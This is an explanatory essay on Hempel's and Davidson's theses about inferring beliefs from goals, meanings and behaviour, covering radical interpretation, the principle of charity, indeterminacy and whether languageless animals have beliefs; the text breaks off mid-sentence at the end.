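# Can beliefs be recovered from knowledge of meaning or from knowledge of goals?

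## The two theses and what they claim

Everyday explanations of what people do appeal to what they believe and want, and understanding what people say requires knowing what their words mean. An observer can't see beliefs, wants or meanings directly, only behaviour, such as someone taking an umbrella, accepting a bet or uttering a sentence. Philosophers of mind and of language both ask how an observer can infer these from behaviour. The same problem arises for anyone trying to work out what a person or a computer program thinks or wants by watching it.

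The two theses come from twentieth-century analytic philosophy. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, held that we can use behaviour to test a claim about what an agent believes only if we also make claims about what the agent wants. Donald Davidson, a philosopher of language and mind, held that we cannot in general find out what a person believes without knowing what their words mean.

The difficulty behind both theses is that one observed thing results from two unobserved things. Suppose a woman would pay at most $2 for a raffle ticket. If she weighs the prize by her chance of winning it, then the probability she assigns to winning, multiplied by the value she places on the prize, equals the value she places on $2, which we can call 2. She might think her chance is 0.2 and value the prize at 10, but a chance of 0.1 and a value of 20 would lead to the same offer, as would 0.4 and 5. An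 observer who knows only her offer has one equation with two unknowns, and would need one of the numbers to find the other by division.

Speech raises the same problem. A man on a boat points at a whale and says "That's a fish." He may mean by "fish" what most English speakers mean and be wrong about whales, or he may use the word for anything with fins that lives in the sea and be right. More remarks from him would help, but each of them also depends on both what he thinks and what he means.

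### Beliefs, goals and meanings

To believe something is to take it to be true. Belief can be all or nothing, or it can come in degrees, as with the woman's 0.2. A person can hold a belief without having it consciously in mind. According to Hempel, anyone who believes that seven and five are twelve also believes that seven speckled hens and five more make twelve speckled hens, even if they have never thought about the hens. He thought this had a limit, because nobody is a good enough logician to believe everything that follows from what they believe.

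A goal is what an agent wants or aims at. Hempel used the word "objectives"; economists and decision theorists, who measure how strongly an agent wants things, use "desires" and "utilities."

Beliefs and goals are both *propositional attitudes*, attitudes that one can specify by giving a proposition, something that is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* uses the example of eggplant for dinner. To believe that there is eggplant for dinner is to hold that proposition true, and to desire it is to want the proposition to be true. Meaning, by contrast, belongs to words and sentences as a particular speaker uses them. Davidson proposed to explain meaning in terms of truth. Someone who knows that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and knows this as part of a theory that covers the whole language, knows what the sentence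 means.

Propositional attitudes are much more finely divided than behaviour. In an example from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), someone offered an apple and a pear points to the apple. He may believe that he is choosing the best apple in the box, or that he is choosing the largest. These are different beliefs even if the best apple is the largest, and the pointing looks the same either way. Hempel went further, arguing that a person may assent to one of two logically equivalent sentences and refuse assent to the other, so an account of someone's beliefs has to keep track of how that person would put them. Language supplies these distinctions because any declarative sentence can follow the words "he believes that", so there are as many possible beliefs to tell apart as there are declarative sentences.

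### Hempel's thesis

Hempel (1905–1997) wanted to know what makes something an explanation. In his best-known account, the deductive-nomological model, explaining a fact means deducing it from scientific laws and a description of the initial conditions (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)*). He moved to Princeton in 1955, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, his approach dominated the philosophy of science for the two decades he spent there.

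Human action was an awkward case for Hempel. Historians explain Bismarck's editing of the Ems telegram in 1870 by saying that he wanted a war with France and believed a sharper text would provoke one, but it isn't obvious that this explanation relies on any law. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that explaining an action by reasons was a different kind of explanation. Hempel disagreed in his 1961 address "Rational Action", and at greater length in his 1965 book *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. Davidson later described him as swimming "against a very strong neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books". To make his case, Hempel had to say what observable behaviour follows from the claim that someone has a certain belief or goal.

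Very little follows from either claim alone. Hempel's example is a man named Henry who believes that the streets are slushy. Henry will put on his galoshes (rubber overshoes) if he wants to go out, wants dry feet, believes that the galoshes will keep them dry and is not in too much of a hurry. Hempel ended this list with "and so on", and it is hard to see how anyone could complete it. Henry might think that galoshes look ridiculous, or be going to a dinner where there is nowhere to leave them. If he liked having wet feet, he would not wear the galoshes, even though he believed the same thing about the streets.

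Inferring someone's goals from their behavior also requires knowing what they believe. If Henry wants a drink of water and someone hands him a glass of clear liquid, he will drink it, provided that he believes it is drinkable water and has no overriding reason to refuse. If he thinks it is paint thinner, he will put it down, and an observer will learn nothing from this about whether he is thirsty.

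Hempel concluded from such cases that a hypothesis about an agent's goals implies a specific action only when combined with hypotheses about the agent's beliefs, and vice versa. *Hempel's thesis* is therefore that behaviour tests a claim about an agent's beliefs only given claims about the agent's goals, and tests a claim about goals only given claims about beliefs. In his words, behaviour tests the two sorts of hypothesis "not separately, but only in suitable pairs", and belief and goal attributions are "epistemically interdependent".

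Hempel thought that beliefs and goals could still be discovered, because an observer often already has good information about one or the other. For example, if an observer has good reason to think that a man's goal is to tell the truth, the man's answers to questions are a fair guide to what he believes. This works only if the observer understands the answers, which Hempel took for granted and Davidson did not.

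### Davidson's thesis

Davidson (1917–2003) came to the problem from the study of choice. He started out in literature and classics at Harvard, moved toward analytic philosophy under W. V. O. Quine's influence, and then worked for years on decision theory, the mathematical theory of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. He ran experiments on whether people choose as the theory requires, and by his own account gave up experimental psychology when he could not build a formal theory to explain one of his results. His other great interest was meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he did not aim to define meaning because he thought that it, like truth, was too elementary to reduce to simpler concepts. He wanted to describe a theory that would let anyone who knew it understand whatever a speaker said.

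He and Hempel had been colleagues in the 1940s, when Hempel helped him through his first lectures in elementary logic. Both held that reasons can cause actions, but they disagreed about how far laws are involved in explaining an action by its reasons.

Davidson brought the two interests together in "Psychology as Philosophy", a paper he gave in 1971 and published in 1974. The paper mainly argues that psychology cannot have strict laws like those of physics. Toward the end, it discusses an assumption that Davidson's own experiments had made. Experimenters commonly describe the options in words, and subjects reply in words. Recording that a subject preferred one gamble to another therefore assumes that the subject and the experimenter meant the same thing by those words. So the measurement of beliefs and desires depended on an untested interpretation of speech.

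*Davidson's thesis* is that we cannot in general identify a person's beliefs without knowing what their words mean, and that we cannot identify those meanings without knowing a good deal about the beliefs. Davidson writes that "Beliefs cannot be ascertained in general without command of a man's language", and that nobody can master the language "without knowing much of what he believes". He says, for example, that unless we could talk with a man, we could not know that the man believed Fermat's last theorem, or that he believed Napoleon had all the qualities of a great general.

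Davidson's examples suit his purpose, but they are not typical of everything people believe. It is hard to imagine any pattern of walking, eating or pointing that would show a belief about Fermat's theorem. A belief that there is water in the glass looks easier to detect from behaviour. Davidson allows for this by hedging his claim with "in general" and, a page earlier, by making an exception for "the most primitive beliefs and desires", which he does not list. How much this exception covers matters a good deal for animals and infants.

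Davidson's reason for the thesis starts from the man on the boat. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what he believes and partly because of what he means by it. Davidson compared this to the problem of choice. Nobody can infer a person's beliefs from his choices without also inferring his desires, just as nobody can decide what a speaker means without also building a theory of what he believes. Belief is an unknown in both problems. Anyone who infers a person's beliefs from his answers therefore relies on outside knowledge of both what the words mean and whether he is trying to tell the truth.

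Both theses describe a mutual dependence, and short summaries tend to mention only one direction. For example, "You can know what people believe only if you know what they want" leaves out that an observer also needs assumptions about people's beliefs to learn what they want from their behaviour. It therefore sounds like advice to establish the wants first and then infer the beliefs. Hempel would accept that order when the wants happen to be known already, but he could not accept it as a general method. Davidson rejected the corresponding order for language outright. In his 1973 essay "The Material Mind", he wrote that it makes no sense to suppose that one could first grasp all of someone's intentions and beliefs and then work out what their words mean. An interpreter has to work on both and correct each by the other.

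### How strong are the claims?

Both theses are claims about what an observer needs in order to work out someone's beliefs. Neither Hempel's formula nor Davidson's implies that the missing item is also enough, so that an observer who knows what someone wants and sees what she does can tell what she believes. The raffle makes this look easy because the observer knows the exact price at which the woman stops and has assumed that she multiplies chances by values. Henry's case is more like real life. An observer who knows that he wants dry feet sees him walk out into the street in ordinary shoes. Henry may believe that the streets are dry or that his galoshes leak, or he may have forgotten that he owns any.

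Knowledge of meaning brings us closer to a person's beliefs than knowledge of goals does, but it is not enough by itself. If a contractor who wants to be paid says "The bridge is safe", his listener can know what the sentence means without knowing whether he believes it. If the listener also knows that the contractor holds the sentence true, the listener knows what he believes, because to hold true a sentence that means that the bridge is safe just is to believe that the bridge is safe. Inferring beliefs from goals and actions requires the further assumption that the agent does what best serves the goals in light of the beliefs, and even then several beliefs may fit the same action.

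The theses can be read as claims about evidence or about the nature of belief itself. On the first reading, they resemble the claim that a doctor cannot tell two diseases apart by the patient's temperature. The patient has one disease or the other, and a better test might show which. Hempel's word "epistemically" and his talk of testing suggest this reading, though he did not hold it in a pure form. He compared beliefs and goals to electric charge. When we call a body charged, we mean more than that it will respond in certain ways to certain tests, because the theory connecting charge with other magnitudes contributes to the word's meaning. He thought that similar but looser connections hold between belief, goal and action, and that they too govern how people use these concepts.

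Davidson went much further. In "Mental Events" (1970) he compared ascribing beliefs with measuring lengths, since nobody can assign a length to one object without assuming a theory that holds for all such objects. But he added that in the case of the mind "the content of a propositional attitude derives from its place in the pattern". If that is right, an interpreter who has all the behavioural evidence and finds two schemes that fit it equally well may not have missed anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson compared such a pair to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without conflicting.

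In *Interpretivism*, Byrne reads Davidson and Daniel Dennett as holding something close to a "bold conjecture", that there is no gap between the truth about a person's beliefs and desires and the best judgements anyone could make about them, and that reflection alone is enough to establish this. Byrne imagines an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human who can discover exactly what you believe and desire. On the disease model, even this interpreter might be wrong about you.

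The difference affects whether looking inside a speaker could settle the matter. In "The Material Mind" Davidson considered a talking machine called Art. Suppose investigators found out exactly which sights, sounds and smells dispose Art to answer "That's a whale." They would know no more about what Art means than anyone knows about a human speaker. Much would still depend on what Art would say on learning that the thing was not a mammal, and so on what Art means by "mammal". Investigators could take Art apart, whereas with a person they would have to run experiments, but Davidson called this an unimportant shortcut. Someone who took the theses to be only about behavioural evidence would have no reason to agree with him, because the machine's insides would be new evidence and might well decide between two interpretations that fitted everything it had ever done.

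Finally, how hard it is to identify beliefs depends a lot on how many are in question at once. A single belief is often easy to identify because the observer already knows so much else. When Henry's wife sees him reach for his galoshes, she knows what he thinks about the streets because she already knows that he hates wet feet and trusts his galoshes, and because they speak the same language. Hempel's remark about information already in hand covers her case, so her success is consistent with his thesis. Strictly, even his "pairs" contain more than one belief and one goal, since explaining why Henry reaches for the galoshes takes several of each.

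Henry's wife plainly does work out individual beliefs of his, but she relies on the many other beliefs and wants she already ascribes to him. Davidson's claim in "Mental Events" that there is "no assigning beliefs to a person one by one" is better read as a point about this reliance than as a denial that she succeeds. If an observer starts with no translations, no known goals and no known beliefs, the question becomes whether behaviour could determine all three together.

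## Davidson's argument that belief and meaning must be worked out together

Davidson's argument leaves goals aside and starts with the other two unknowns, belief and meaning. It concerns an interpreter who meets a language for the first time, with no dictionary and no bilingual to ask, and who knows nothing in advance about what its speakers think. Davidson's name for this interpreter's task is *radical interpretation*. The core of the argument, which Davidson gave in "Psychology as Philosophy", comes to this:

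1. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what the sentence means and partly because of what the speaker believes.
2. At the outset, the interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
3. Different combinations of meaning and belief can lead a speaker to hold the same sentences true in the same circumstances.
4. So the interpreter cannot find the meanings first and then the beliefs, or the beliefs first and then the meanings. He has to work out both together.

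To hold a sentence true is to accept it as true. This attitude is useful to an interpreter because he can often recognise it without understanding the sentence. A tourist who sees a woman nod firmly at a line in a foreign newspaper can tell that she accepts it, though he doesn't know what it says. Davidson leaves (3) implicit, but he needs it because if only one combination of meaning and belief could produce each pattern of assent, the pattern would be enough to identify both.

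These steps apply only to someone who uses speech as evidence, so they do not yet establish Davidson's thesis. A person could accept them and still hope to learn a man's beliefs from his silent behavior, then use those beliefs to interpret his words. Davidson rejects this approach on the separate premise that beliefs differ as finely as sentences do. This is why pointing at an apple did not show whether the man thought it the largest or the best. Davidson infers that finding out what someone believes is no easier than interpreting his speech, and then makes the stronger claim that the two problems are identical.

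That last step is doubtful. Silent behaviour could help in the apple case. Someone could offer the man a second box in which the largest apple is badly bruised, and if he takes a small sound one, he was probably not after size the first time. This test assumes something about what he wants, but it does not rely on any of his words. Also, Davidson's distinctions are "as fine as our language provides", which means the language of whoever describes the belief. English has two sentences for what the man thinks, but that does not prove that he has two thoughts to tell apart. So the premise supports the thesis for beliefs like the one about Fermat's last theorem, but much less for the simple beliefs that creatures without language might have.

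### How radical interpretation works

Davidson adapted the idea from Quine's *radical translation*. Ludwig (2011) explains in *Donald Davidson* that Quine's translator produces a translation manual based on what stimulates a stranger's senses. Davidson's interpreter instead produces a theory of truth for the stranger's language, based on things in the surroundings that both people can perceive, such as rain or rabbits.

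The model for such a theory came from the logician Alfred Tarski. It has a finite list of axioms, which give the contribution of each word and each way of combining words. From these, one can derive a theorem for every sentence in the language, in the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *s* names the sentence and *p* states a condition in the theorist's own language. Philosophers call these theorems *T-sentences*. Ludwig gives a small French example. One axiom has "Jean" refer to John and another has "Marie" refer to Mary. A third makes a name followed by "aime" and another name true if and only if the first person loves the second, and a fourth deals with "Ce n'est pas le cas que". Together they entail that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if it is not the case that John loves Mary. The axioms have to be finite in number because people learn a limited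 vocabulary and can then understand sentences that they have never heard.

Tarski required the right-hand side of each T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left, so he took translation for granted and used it to define truth. Davidson instead assumed that the interpreter already understands truth, and wanted to use that understanding to find out what the sentences mean.

The interpreter starts by noting which sentences a speaker holds true and when. The most helpful are those whose acceptance changes with the surroundings. Suppose a man accepts a certain sentence when it is raining near him and at no other time. The interpreter wants to get from this fact about what he accepts to a T-sentence, which states what would make the sentence true: for this man at a given time, it is true if and only if it is raining near him then. The correlation does not entail the T-sentence, since the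 man could be wrong about the weather whenever he speaks. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the man is usually right about rain.

Once the interpreter has several T-sentences, he divides the sentences into words and looks for axioms that entail the T-sentences. The axioms also yield T-sentences for sentences he has not heard yet, so he can predict when the speaker will accept those sentences. If a prediction fails, he can revise an axiom or conclude that the speaker has made a mistake.

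The assumption about rain is an instance of the *principle of charity*, which has two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are consistent, so that she does not accept a sentence and its denial at the same time. He also assumes that she is mostly right about her surroundings. According to Ludwig, Davidson later called these the Principle of Coherence and the Principle of Correspondence. The first helps mainly with interpreting words like "not" and "and", and the second with words for things that people can see.

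### Ducks and a coot

Suppose an interpreter stands beside a pond with a woman whose language he does not know. She points at a duck and says "Tavi". She says it again about two more ducks and then about a coot, a black waterbird with a white bill that swims much as ducks do but belongs to a different family. She says "Bo tavi" about a heron, and she never accepts "Tavi" and "Bo tavi" for the same bird at once.

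If she is consistent, "bo" probably works like "not". The interpreter can write an axiom on which "bo" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true. For "tavi" he has several options:

| "Tavi" is true of | She believes that the fourth bird is | Her mistakes about the five birds |
|---|---|---|
| ducks | a duck | 1 |
| ducks and coots | a duck or a coot | 0 |
| herons | a heron | 5 |

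All three rows fit everything she has said. The last row fits because a woman who mistook ducks and coots for herons, and the heron for something else, would talk this way. The interpreter has observed nothing that excludes it, and he rejects it only because he assumes she is mostly right about what is in front of her.

Choosing between the other two rows by charity is harder. If the interpreter simply counted mistakes, he would choose "ducks and coots". But Davidson allowed "some slack for error or difference of opinion". This slack is needed because an interpreter who changed a word's meaning whenever this would save the speaker from a mistake would end up with absurd meanings. If the woman said "Tavi" of a floating log at dusk, he would have to conclude that the word also covers logs seen at dusk. A coot on the far side of a pond is easy to mistake for a duck, so one such mistake counts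 for little against the first row.

The interpreter can look for more evidence. He can wait until the coot swims up close, and if the woman then says "Bo tavi", she had probably mistaken it for a duck. Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) describes a similar case, in which a speaker says "raton" whenever a mouse appears and then says it of a skilfully made mechanical mouse. The interpreter can show the speaker the mechanism and see how he responds.

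If she says "Tavi" again, the second row looks better, but the interpreter can still keep the first. Perhaps "tavi" means duck, and she thinks coots are a kind of duck, as the man on the boat may think whales are a kind of fish. Her mistake would then be about coots in general, and looking more closely at the bird would not correct it. He could ask her whether coots and ducks are the same kind of bird, but he would have to ask in her language, using a word he has translated as "kind". If her answer conflicted with the first row, he could reconsider that translation too.

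When two schemes for interpreting a speaker compete, one usually becomes too contorted to be worth keeping. But Davidson claims that two schemes may sometimes fit equally well even when all the evidence is in. In his own example, which Gross (2012) discusses at length in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, someone calls a thing green when the interpreter expected "blue". She may be wrong about its colour, or she may use "green" for some shades that the interpreter calls blue.

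### Can an interpreter observe holding true?

The premise that people hold a sentence true because of what it means and what they believe has a few exceptions. A churchgoer may hold true a line of a Latin creed that she cannot translate, because she trusts the church. She believes that the sentence is true without believing what it means. Such cases could hardly be typical, since someone has to understand the creed for there to be anything to take on trust.

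It is less obvious that the interpreter can observe what a speaker holds true. To hold a sentence true is to believe that it is true, so the interpreter starts out with some knowledge of the speaker's mind. Davidson thought this harmless because the interpreter can recognise the attitude without knowing what the sentence means or which belief lies behind it. Ludwig describes holding true as an intermediate stage in Davidson's account. The ultimate evidence is behaviour, and Davidson assumes that an interpreter can work out from it which sentences a speaker holds true.

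But people also say things they do not hold true. The woman at the pond might be teasing the interpreter, or telling him what she would like for dinner. Davidson concedes that what people say often shows their attitudes to their sentences only indirectly, and that he knows of no simple relation between a speaker's intentions and what her words mean. Gross points out that insincerity is no problem if the interpreter already has a list of the sentences the woman really holds true, because he can check what she says against it. If he has to compile the list from her behaviour, it is less clear that he can set insincerity aside. To take "Tavi" as a sign of what she accepts, he has to assume that she is trying to tell him the truth. That is an assumption about her goals, so Hempel's problem arises before he has translated any of her words.

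### Does charity assume the beliefs it is meant to find?

An interpreter who assumes that the woman is mostly right about birds seems to presuppose the beliefs he set out to discover. Ludwig himself writes that the principle of charity "fixes belief to solve for meaning".

This method is less circular than it seems, because the interpreter assumes only that most of the speaker's beliefs about the birds in front of her are true, not what those beliefs are. He infers from what prompts her to speak that she takes a particular bird for a duck, and he can revise that conclusion later. Similarly, a surveyor can assume that most of his readings are accurate without assuming what any of them will be.

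Still, the interpreter never tests the general assumption that the speaker is mostly right. Whenever his theory implies that the speaker is wrong about almost everything, he takes that as a reason to change the theory. "Right" here means right by the interpreter's own standards. If he thinks that coots are ducks, he will see four ducks on the pond and no doubtful case will arise.

Davidson replied that nobody could be wrong about almost everything. Someone who thinks he has seen a mouse disappear behind a chair may be mistaken, but he could not have this belief without many true beliefs about what mice and chairs are. Each of his beliefs might be false, but it doesn't follow that all of them might be false together. Similarly, any banknote in his pocket might have the highest serial number there, but they cannot all have it. Davidson recognized that this argument doesn't rule out someone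 knowing what a mouse is and yet being wrong every time he thinks he has seen one.

To close the loophole, Davidson argued that in the simplest cases, words and thoughts are about whatever regularly causes them. If mice regularly cause someone to hold the sentence "That's a mouse" true, then the sentence is about mice and is usually true when that person holds it true. No one first learns what a concept is and then discovers which things it applies to.

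This is a good account of words that people learn by having things pointed out to them, but it works less well for other words. Davidson's own example is "guanaco", the name of a relative of the llama. A man may know that guanacos are not llamas and yet say "That's a guanaco" whenever he sees a llama. Llamas cause him to say it, but he is still talking about guanacos, because of how he connects the word with others such as "llama" and "camel". Davidson answered that words like these must connect somewhere with words we learned through direct exposure. Even if he is right, an interpreter at the pond doesn't know in advance which sort of word "tavi" is.

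What an interpreter has to assume about a speaker may also not be true of her. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* observes that Davidson infers what correct belief ascription requires from the constraints a radical interpreter must meet to succeed. But perhaps a speaker could be wrong about almost everything, and then nobody could interpret her from scratch. To rule this out, Davidson needs the further claim that anyone who speaks a language must be interpretable from scratch. Ludwig points out that Davidson's argument then depends heavily on radical interpretation. If the interpreter's evidence is not enough for him to succeed even with charity, Davidson can no longer defend charity on the ground that success requires it.

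### Is the evidence enough?

Ludwig doubts that it is. If a word is correlated with one feature of the surroundings, it is correlated with many others. To adapt an example of Quine's, wherever there is a duck, there are also attached parts of a duck and a brief stage in a duck's life. The woman's saying "Tavi" also depends on light travelling from the duck to her eyes. An interpreter could take her sentence to be about the light and treat the duck as a background condition. If he did this systematically, he would have a very different theory of her language. Charity would not help him choose between the theories, because each would make her consistent and mostly right.

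Davidson later suggested that a second person narrows the options for what a thought is about. On his view, when two people respond alike to something and to each other's responses, they are thinking about the common cause of their responses. Ludwig objects that there are too many common causes. Two people watching the news on television are both responding to events on the screen, in the newsroom, in satellites and in the distant place the news is about.

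In practice, the interpreter would assume that the woman notices whole ducks, as he does, because she is human. Ludwig agrees that this would rule out most of the alternatives, but he sees a drawback: the interpreter would be relying on knowledge of his own mind, and Davidson had claimed that observing others from the outside is enough. This seems acceptable for anyone who just wants to understand the woman, but it matters to Davidson because of what he wanted to conclude about the nature of meaning.

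If two theories fit all the evidence but one of them may still be the right one, as with the two diseases, the evidence *underdetermines* the answer. Davidson held that the answer is instead *indeterminate*, meaning that no further fact makes one theory right, because there are no facts about meaning beyond what a radical interpreter's evidence can settle. In a 2005 book on Davidson, Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig found no persuasive argument for this and raised two objections.

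Their first objection is that people know what they think and mean without having to observe their own behaviour. The woman at the pond surely knows whether she took the coot for a duck. If she does, there is a fact that the interpreter has missed.

Gross replies that the objection confuses two claims. Davidson is committed to the claim that the interpreter's evidence is enough to establish what the speaker believes, but not to the claim that she has to use that evidence herself. She may know her own mind directly without knowing anything that the two schemes leave out. Suppose she says, in her own language, "By 'tavi' I mean tavi". The interpreter translates this on one scheme as saying that she means ducks, and on the other as saying that she means ducks or coots. Her remark is true on both schemes, so it gives the interpreter no reason to prefer either.

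This seems to me a successful defence, but—

as Gross makes clear—it is only a defence. It removes a reason for thinking that Davidson is wrong about the evidence without giving a reason to think that he is right.

Gross himself questions Davidson's restriction of the interpreter to what an observer could notice without instruments, since people who study meaning also measure reaction times and brain activity. For example, the English noun "drink" may be one word for anything people drink, which listeners narrow to alcohol when someone shaken says "I need a drink" and gestures toward a bar. Or English may have two nouns that sound the same. Researchers could ask whether a person might lose one use and keep the other. They could also look for the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical activity after about 400 milliseconds that goes with extra effort in fitting meanings together. Such evidence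 might decide a question that ordinary observation left open, but Gross thinks it far from obvious that it would settle trade-offs between belief and meaning, so it may not help with the coot example.

### Are the remaining differences harmless?

Davidson compares different acceptable interpretations of a speaker to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The comparison implies that a rule can convert one interpretation into another, just as a rule converts 50 degrees Fahrenheit into 10 degrees Celsius.

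A rule also connects the two duck schemes. Wherever the woman believes that a bird is a duck under one scheme, she believes that it is a duck or a coot under the other. The interpreter can use either scheme to predict when she will say "Tavi", as long as he doesn't mix them. If he took "tavi" to mean duck and thought she believed only that the fourth bird was a duck or a coot, he would have no reason to expect her to call it "tavi".

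The comparison breaks down when we ask whether what she said was true. According to one scheme, "Tavi", said of the fourth bird, is true if and only if the bird is a duck. According to the other, it is true if and only if the bird is a duck or a coot. Together, these imply that the bird is a duck if and only if it is a duck or a coot, which is false because it is a coot, not a duck. So the two T-sentences cannot both be right. Readings of 50 and 10 degrees never lead to such a contradiction. Lepore and Ludwig's second objection to Davidson is of this kind, and Gross reports that Davidson credited a version of it to the philosopher Ian Hacking.

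Davidson answered that a sentence is true only in a language, and that we can take the woman's utterance to belong to either of two languages as long as we adjust the rest of our account of her. Her utterance is then false in one language and true in the other, which is no contradiction. Lepore and Ludwig replied that her language would have to be identical to two different languages. Gross thinks this reply misses Davidson's point, since Davidson can deny that any single language is hers. But Gross adds that developing this idea would raise serious obstacles, and he does not try to settle the matter.

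Ludwig has another objection to the comparison. We can choose between temperature scales because numbers have more structure than we need to measure temperature. Twenty is twice ten, but a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10. An interpreter's language has no such extra structure compared with the speaker's, because the speaker could just as well be interpreting the interpreter. Gross asks why extra structure should be necessary. A square fits its own outline in several positions, though neither has more structure than the other.

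Davidson himself noted a limit to the comparison. We can choose Celsius once and keep it, but in "Mental Events" he argued that an interpreter must be ready to revise his scheme as evidence comes in. The interpreter could safely settle on one scheme for good only if he knew that it would suit all possible evidence, and he can't know that.

Whether the differences are harmless therefore depends on what we want to know. We can use either scheme to predict which birds the woman will call "tavi", but the schemes disagree about whether she was wrong about the fourth bird, and on Davidson's view no further fact decides this. That is easier to accept about a coot than about a witness who says the getaway car was green, when the court wants to know whether she misjudged the colour or just uses the word broadly. A few more questions would probably settle the witness's case. Davidson's claim concerns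 only disagreements that remain after every such question, and nobody has shown how often any remain.

### From meanings to beliefs

Suppose the interpreter has overcome these difficulties and has a complete theory of what the woman's sentences mean, along with a list of the sentences she holds true. For each sentence on the list that the woman understands, the interpreter can infer what she believes, as with the contractor's "The bridge is safe".

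For this to work, the theory has to give the meanings of her sentences, and a theory of truth can be correct without doing so. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because both are true, but nobody could learn what the sentence means from this. Davidson at first thought that words like "that" would rule out such theories. A theory that confused white with green would make "That is white" true when said of grass, and speakers would not accept the sentence in that case. As Ludwig recounts, critics showed in 1976 that this test does not rule out enough theories. A theory of French can have the axiom that "dort" is true of a person if and only if the person is sleeping and the earth moves. Because the earth always moves, the theory never gets a truth condition wrong. But an interpreter who treated it as a theory of meaning would conclude that anyone who says "Marie dort" has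 a belief about the motion of the earth.

Davidson's own premise that beliefs can differ even when they are true in the same circumstances explains the problem. For example, the belief that Marie is sleeping is not the belief that she is sleeping and the earth moves. Davidson responded by requiring that the theory also pass the tests of radical interpretation. Ludwig doubts that this guarantees the right meanings. He thinks the interpreter needs to know that the right-hand side of each T-sentence translates the left, which is what Tarski had assumed.

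Even with the right meanings, the list covers only beliefs that she has sentences for. Davidson assumed that speakers generally hold true a sentence for each of their beliefs, and Gross notes that this assumption is not trivial. If "tavi" covers both ducks and coots, the woman may still have believed that the fourth bird was specifically a duck. Unless her language has a narrower word or phrase, no sentence on the list will express that belief.

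The list also leaves out how sure she is. A speaker either holds a sentence true or doesn't, whereas the woman with the raffle ticket thought her chance of winning was 0.2. She might hold neither "I will win" nor "I won't" true, and an interpreter could not get the number from a complete translation of her language. He could ask her for it if she has words for probabilities. Otherwise he would have to look at what she is willing to pay or risk, which depends on what she wants.

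## Whether beliefs can be identified in creatures without language

A dog accepts no sentences, so an interpreter has nothing to translate. If Davidson's thesis held without exception, nobody could find out what a dog believes. Davidson went further and argued, in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), that a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson held that a creature cannot have any thoughts unless it can interpret someone else's speech. By "thoughts" he meant all the propositional attitudes, including beliefs, hopes and fears. He did not think that thinking is silent talking, and he allowed that people may have thoughts they can't find words for.

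### The dog and the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm gave an example to support the view that we can identify beliefs in creatures without language. His dog is chasing a neighbour's cat toward an oak when the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right.

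Davidson added that the oak happens to be the oldest tree nearby. He asked whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree, or that it climbed the same tree as last time. These would be different beliefs in a person, but Davidson found it hard even to make sense of such questions about the dog.

Davidson argued that even if we say only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. No fixed list of these beliefs is required, but an observer checking for them would soon come to some that nobody knows how to look for in a dog.

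The question about the oldest tree has a better answer than Davidson suggests. Suppose Malcolm takes the dog to a park, where a cat runs toward a sapling surrounded by ancient trees. If the dog barks up the sapling as readily as it barked up the old tree, the tree's age doesn't affect what the dog does, and we have no reason to mention age when we describe what the dog thinks. This wouldn't show that the dog has the concept of a tree. But it might think only that the cat is up there, in one of the tall things that cats climb, and it could think that without knowing anything about soil and water.

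Davidson admitted that considerations like these suggest only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language. He had a different argument for the stronger conclusion that there can't be any.

### From belief to the concept of belief

Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
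2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has a language.

The first premise is plausible. Even someone who only wonders whether a gun is loaded has to believe a good deal about guns.

To support the second premise, Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken. He used surprise as an example. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud noise could startle him whatever he believed, but to be surprised about the coin he has to realize that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed only that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, not that people have such thoughts all the time.

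Davidson was willing to look for surprise even in a creature that doesn't speak. The philosopher Donald Weiss had imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who grows up on Earth alone and without language. Arthur finds a piece of metal that he can't hammer into shape even after heating it. He paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complained that Weiss's description begged the question, but he agreed that if Arthur was surprised, then Arthur had beliefs and thoughts about those beliefs.

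The third premise draws on radical interpretation, where an interpreter can attribute a speaker's mistakes to false beliefs, as he might with the woman who called a coot "tavi". In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson argued that we understand belief only through its role in explaining such mistakes, so only a creature that interprets speech can have the concept of belief.

By 1982 Davidson was more cautious. He still thought that communicating in language was enough to give someone the idea of a world that exists independently of what anyone believes, but he admitted that he didn't know how to show that nothing else could, and offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can see the direction of a distant object but can't work out how far away it is, because that takes sightings from two places. Davidson suggested that another speaker gives us the second place. Roskies objects that two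 creatures might get the same benefit by acting together on an object, without speaking. She adds that a creature can't compare its view with another's unless it already takes the other to be part of the external world.

The second premise seems to me the weaker one,

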